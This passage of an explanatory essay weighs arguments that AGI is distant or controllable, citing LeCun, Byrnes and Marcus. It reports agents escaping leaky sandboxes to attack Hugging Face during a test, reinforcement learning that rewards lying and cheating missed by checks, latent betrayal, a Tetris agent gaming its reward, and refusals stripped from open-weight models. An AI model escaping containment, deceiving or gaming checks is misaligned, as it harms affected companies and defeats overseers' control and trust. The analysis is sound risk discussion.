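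Others accept a late date for AGI but still see reason to plan for it. Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that AGI deserves serious attention even if it comes much later than company leaders expect. He argued that people would put some time into planning if there were even a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030. Byrnes adds that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement. He estimates that even if AGI were 25 years away, he would be much more likely to die from it than from everything else combined.

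Extra time also helps only if people know what to prepare for. If Byrnes is right that the new method will look irrelevant until two years before superintelligence, twenty years could pass without any useful warning. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that weaker and less efficient versions will come first, companies will mix them with LLMs, and someone with a huge cluster will have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter cites the game of Go, where AI took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and estimates that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from a skilled amateur's level to far beyond the best human.

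The comment makes a two-year leap look less likely, as does LeCun's belief in gradual progress. The argument from distance therefore works for the next decade or two, if we also assume that the missing idea is hard to find. It lowers the conditional estimate only if people spend the extra years on safety work that will still apply to whatever replaces LLMs.

### "LLMs have no goals of their own, so they stay tools"

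Respondents in the "tool" cluster of Field's survey held this view, and LeCun applied it to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

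Byrnes is far more worried than LeCun, but in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he argues that LLMs can be trusted to some degree. He reasons that an LLM learns to write whatever comes next in human text, so when it does something clever, it is nearly always because a person would have written the same thing in that situation. A person who is kind in ordinary text is usually not planning a betrayal, and an LLM that copies such text picks up the same pattern.

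Byrnes argues that most of an LLM's competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult proof. An untrained network would produce the correct proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. Text prediction accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, or about 95%. Byrnes claims 99%, but either number supports his point.

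In the same account, Byrnes explains how training can give an LLM goals. He sorts an early model's behaviour into kindness that would last, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and incoherent or grumpy output. Training on human preferences removes most of the third kind but cannot separate the first two, because they look the same until the model has a chance to betray. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever gets a task done, including lying and cheating when the checks miss them, and so favours ruthlessness. As evidence, he cites heavy users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

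He sketched his three categories without measuring anything, and he doesn't know whether better-designed training could avoid the effect. But most of the recent gains in mathematics, programming and long tasks came from reinforcement learning. The more a system's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the less the comparison with a harmless imitator applies to it.

Agent software, which keeps running a model until its task is done, is another source of goals. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test would score them. They needed only a task and a way out of the sandbox, not a lasting desire for power, so LeCun's description of obedient agents may be accurate without being very reassuring.

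LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", and better sandboxes probably would have prevented this one. But his conclusion holds only if everyone who runs capable agents contains them well, yet he says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher named the same weakness as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm to the world.

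The argument also has a gap when doubters use it, because if LLMs never become AGI, the fact that they are tools is no evidence about the system that does. It lowers only the estimated risk from AI short of AGI. The system LeCun wants to build would have goals. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants it to plan its actions "so as to fulfill an objective". The argument can lower the estimated risk given AGI only for someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI without acquiring goals, and that person doesn't doubt scaling.

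### "The next method can be designed to be controllable"

In the Paris talk, LeCun said he wants future systems to learn world models, meaning internal models of how things behave, from video and other sensory input. They should also have lasting memory, reason, plan, and be "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted this with LLMs, which developers make safe by fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of good behaviour. Developpez.com describes his proposal as goal-driven systems with built-in guardrails.

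A system that predicts the results of its actions and compares them with a written objective could, in principle, reject any plan that breaks a written rule. An LLM has no such list of rules, and fine-tuning may fail on a request unlike any the model was trained on. LeCun nonetheless defended fine-tuning in Seoul as a way to stop LLMs from giving dangerous answers, so he seems to think it is good enough for weak systems.

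Byrnes expects a similar kind of system but draws the opposite conclusion. He predicts a form of reinforcement learning in which the AI learns a model of the world and plans with it. The AI's goals come from a reward function, a piece of code that scores what happens, and programmers are bad at writing down exactly what they want. In one of his examples, a program that played Tetris learned to pause the game for ever to avoid losing. An explicit objective is easier to read than an LLM's weights, which supports LeCun's view, but people can read an objective without noticing a loophole.

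Such a system would also lose the benefits of imitation. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man queue for ice cream. Observers learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but they don't start wanting to queue unless they already want ice cream. In the same way, an AI that learned everything about human kindness would not want to be kind as a result. Its programmers would have to put that desire into the reward function, and Byrnes, who works on this problem, says nobody knows how.

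If Byrnes's figure of 95% is roughly right, almost the whole safety field is studying systems that he and LeCun expect to become obsolete. Tests of an AI that keeps learning would also be harder to trust, because it might fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out a month later.

He is especially wary of safety claims from researchers who want to replace LLMs. Nearly all those he can think of describe their work in reassuring terms such as "controllability", and he believes they are sincere but mistaken. LeCun used almost the same word in Paris. Commercial interest may also play a part, since LeCun's company would benefit if people came to see LLMs as limited and less safe.

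Neither Byrnes nor LeCun has a working system to support his argument. Byrnes's argument depends on a design that nobody has built, and he is less pessimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky, disagreeing with him, for example, about how small a target developers would have to hit. LeCun's comparison with jets is also weaker than it sounds, because engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, and that approach works for AI only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

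If LeCun is right that designers can write an objective that rules out disaster, and if the first developers to succeed use such a design, then the estimated risk of catastrophe given AGI should be low whenever AGI arrives. The argument depends entirely on those two premises, because doubt about LLMs implies only that AGI will come from a different kind of system, which could as easily be more dangerous as less.

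### "Only AGI could be catastrophic"

People who dismiss AI risk because AGI is distant often assume that only AGI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun comes close to this when he says that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The reply is that a catastrophe doesn't require AI to control anyone. Axios distinguishes the risk of people losing control of AI from the risk of people using it as a weapon, for instance to make biological or chemical weapons more easily.

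In his 2023 interview with AFP, as published by Briefly, Marcus described a third possibility in which people use AI to cause chaos in the markets, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the quarrel escalates into nuclear war. That scenario requires only software that can deceive people at scale. Asked about extinction, he said, "I don't know."

LeCun's answer to concerns about misuse is that developers can fine-tune LLMs to refuse dangerous requests. This assumes the fine-tuning stays in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, can train it further and remove the refusals. LeCun has long supported open models, and Axios lists free, powerful ones among the things that could help people who want to do harm.

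Whether the argument succeeds depends on what counts as catastrophe. It is quite strong for extinction if we also assume that neither weaker AI nor the people using it could kill everyone. The reasons Marcus gave in May 2025 support this assumption, since a species spread over the whole planet is hard to eliminate by accident. An engineered pandemic is probably the most serious challenge to that assumption, because a disease can reach remote places without anyone intending it to.

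The argument fails for disasters that kill millions. In May 2025, Marcus thought catastrophe likely and extinction vanishingly unlikely. The hypothetical person who doubted AGI altogether put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, not counting weaker AI. If she also saw a 2% chance that people would cause a catastrophe with weaker AI, her total would be 2.1%, and further doubt about scaling could hardly reduce it.
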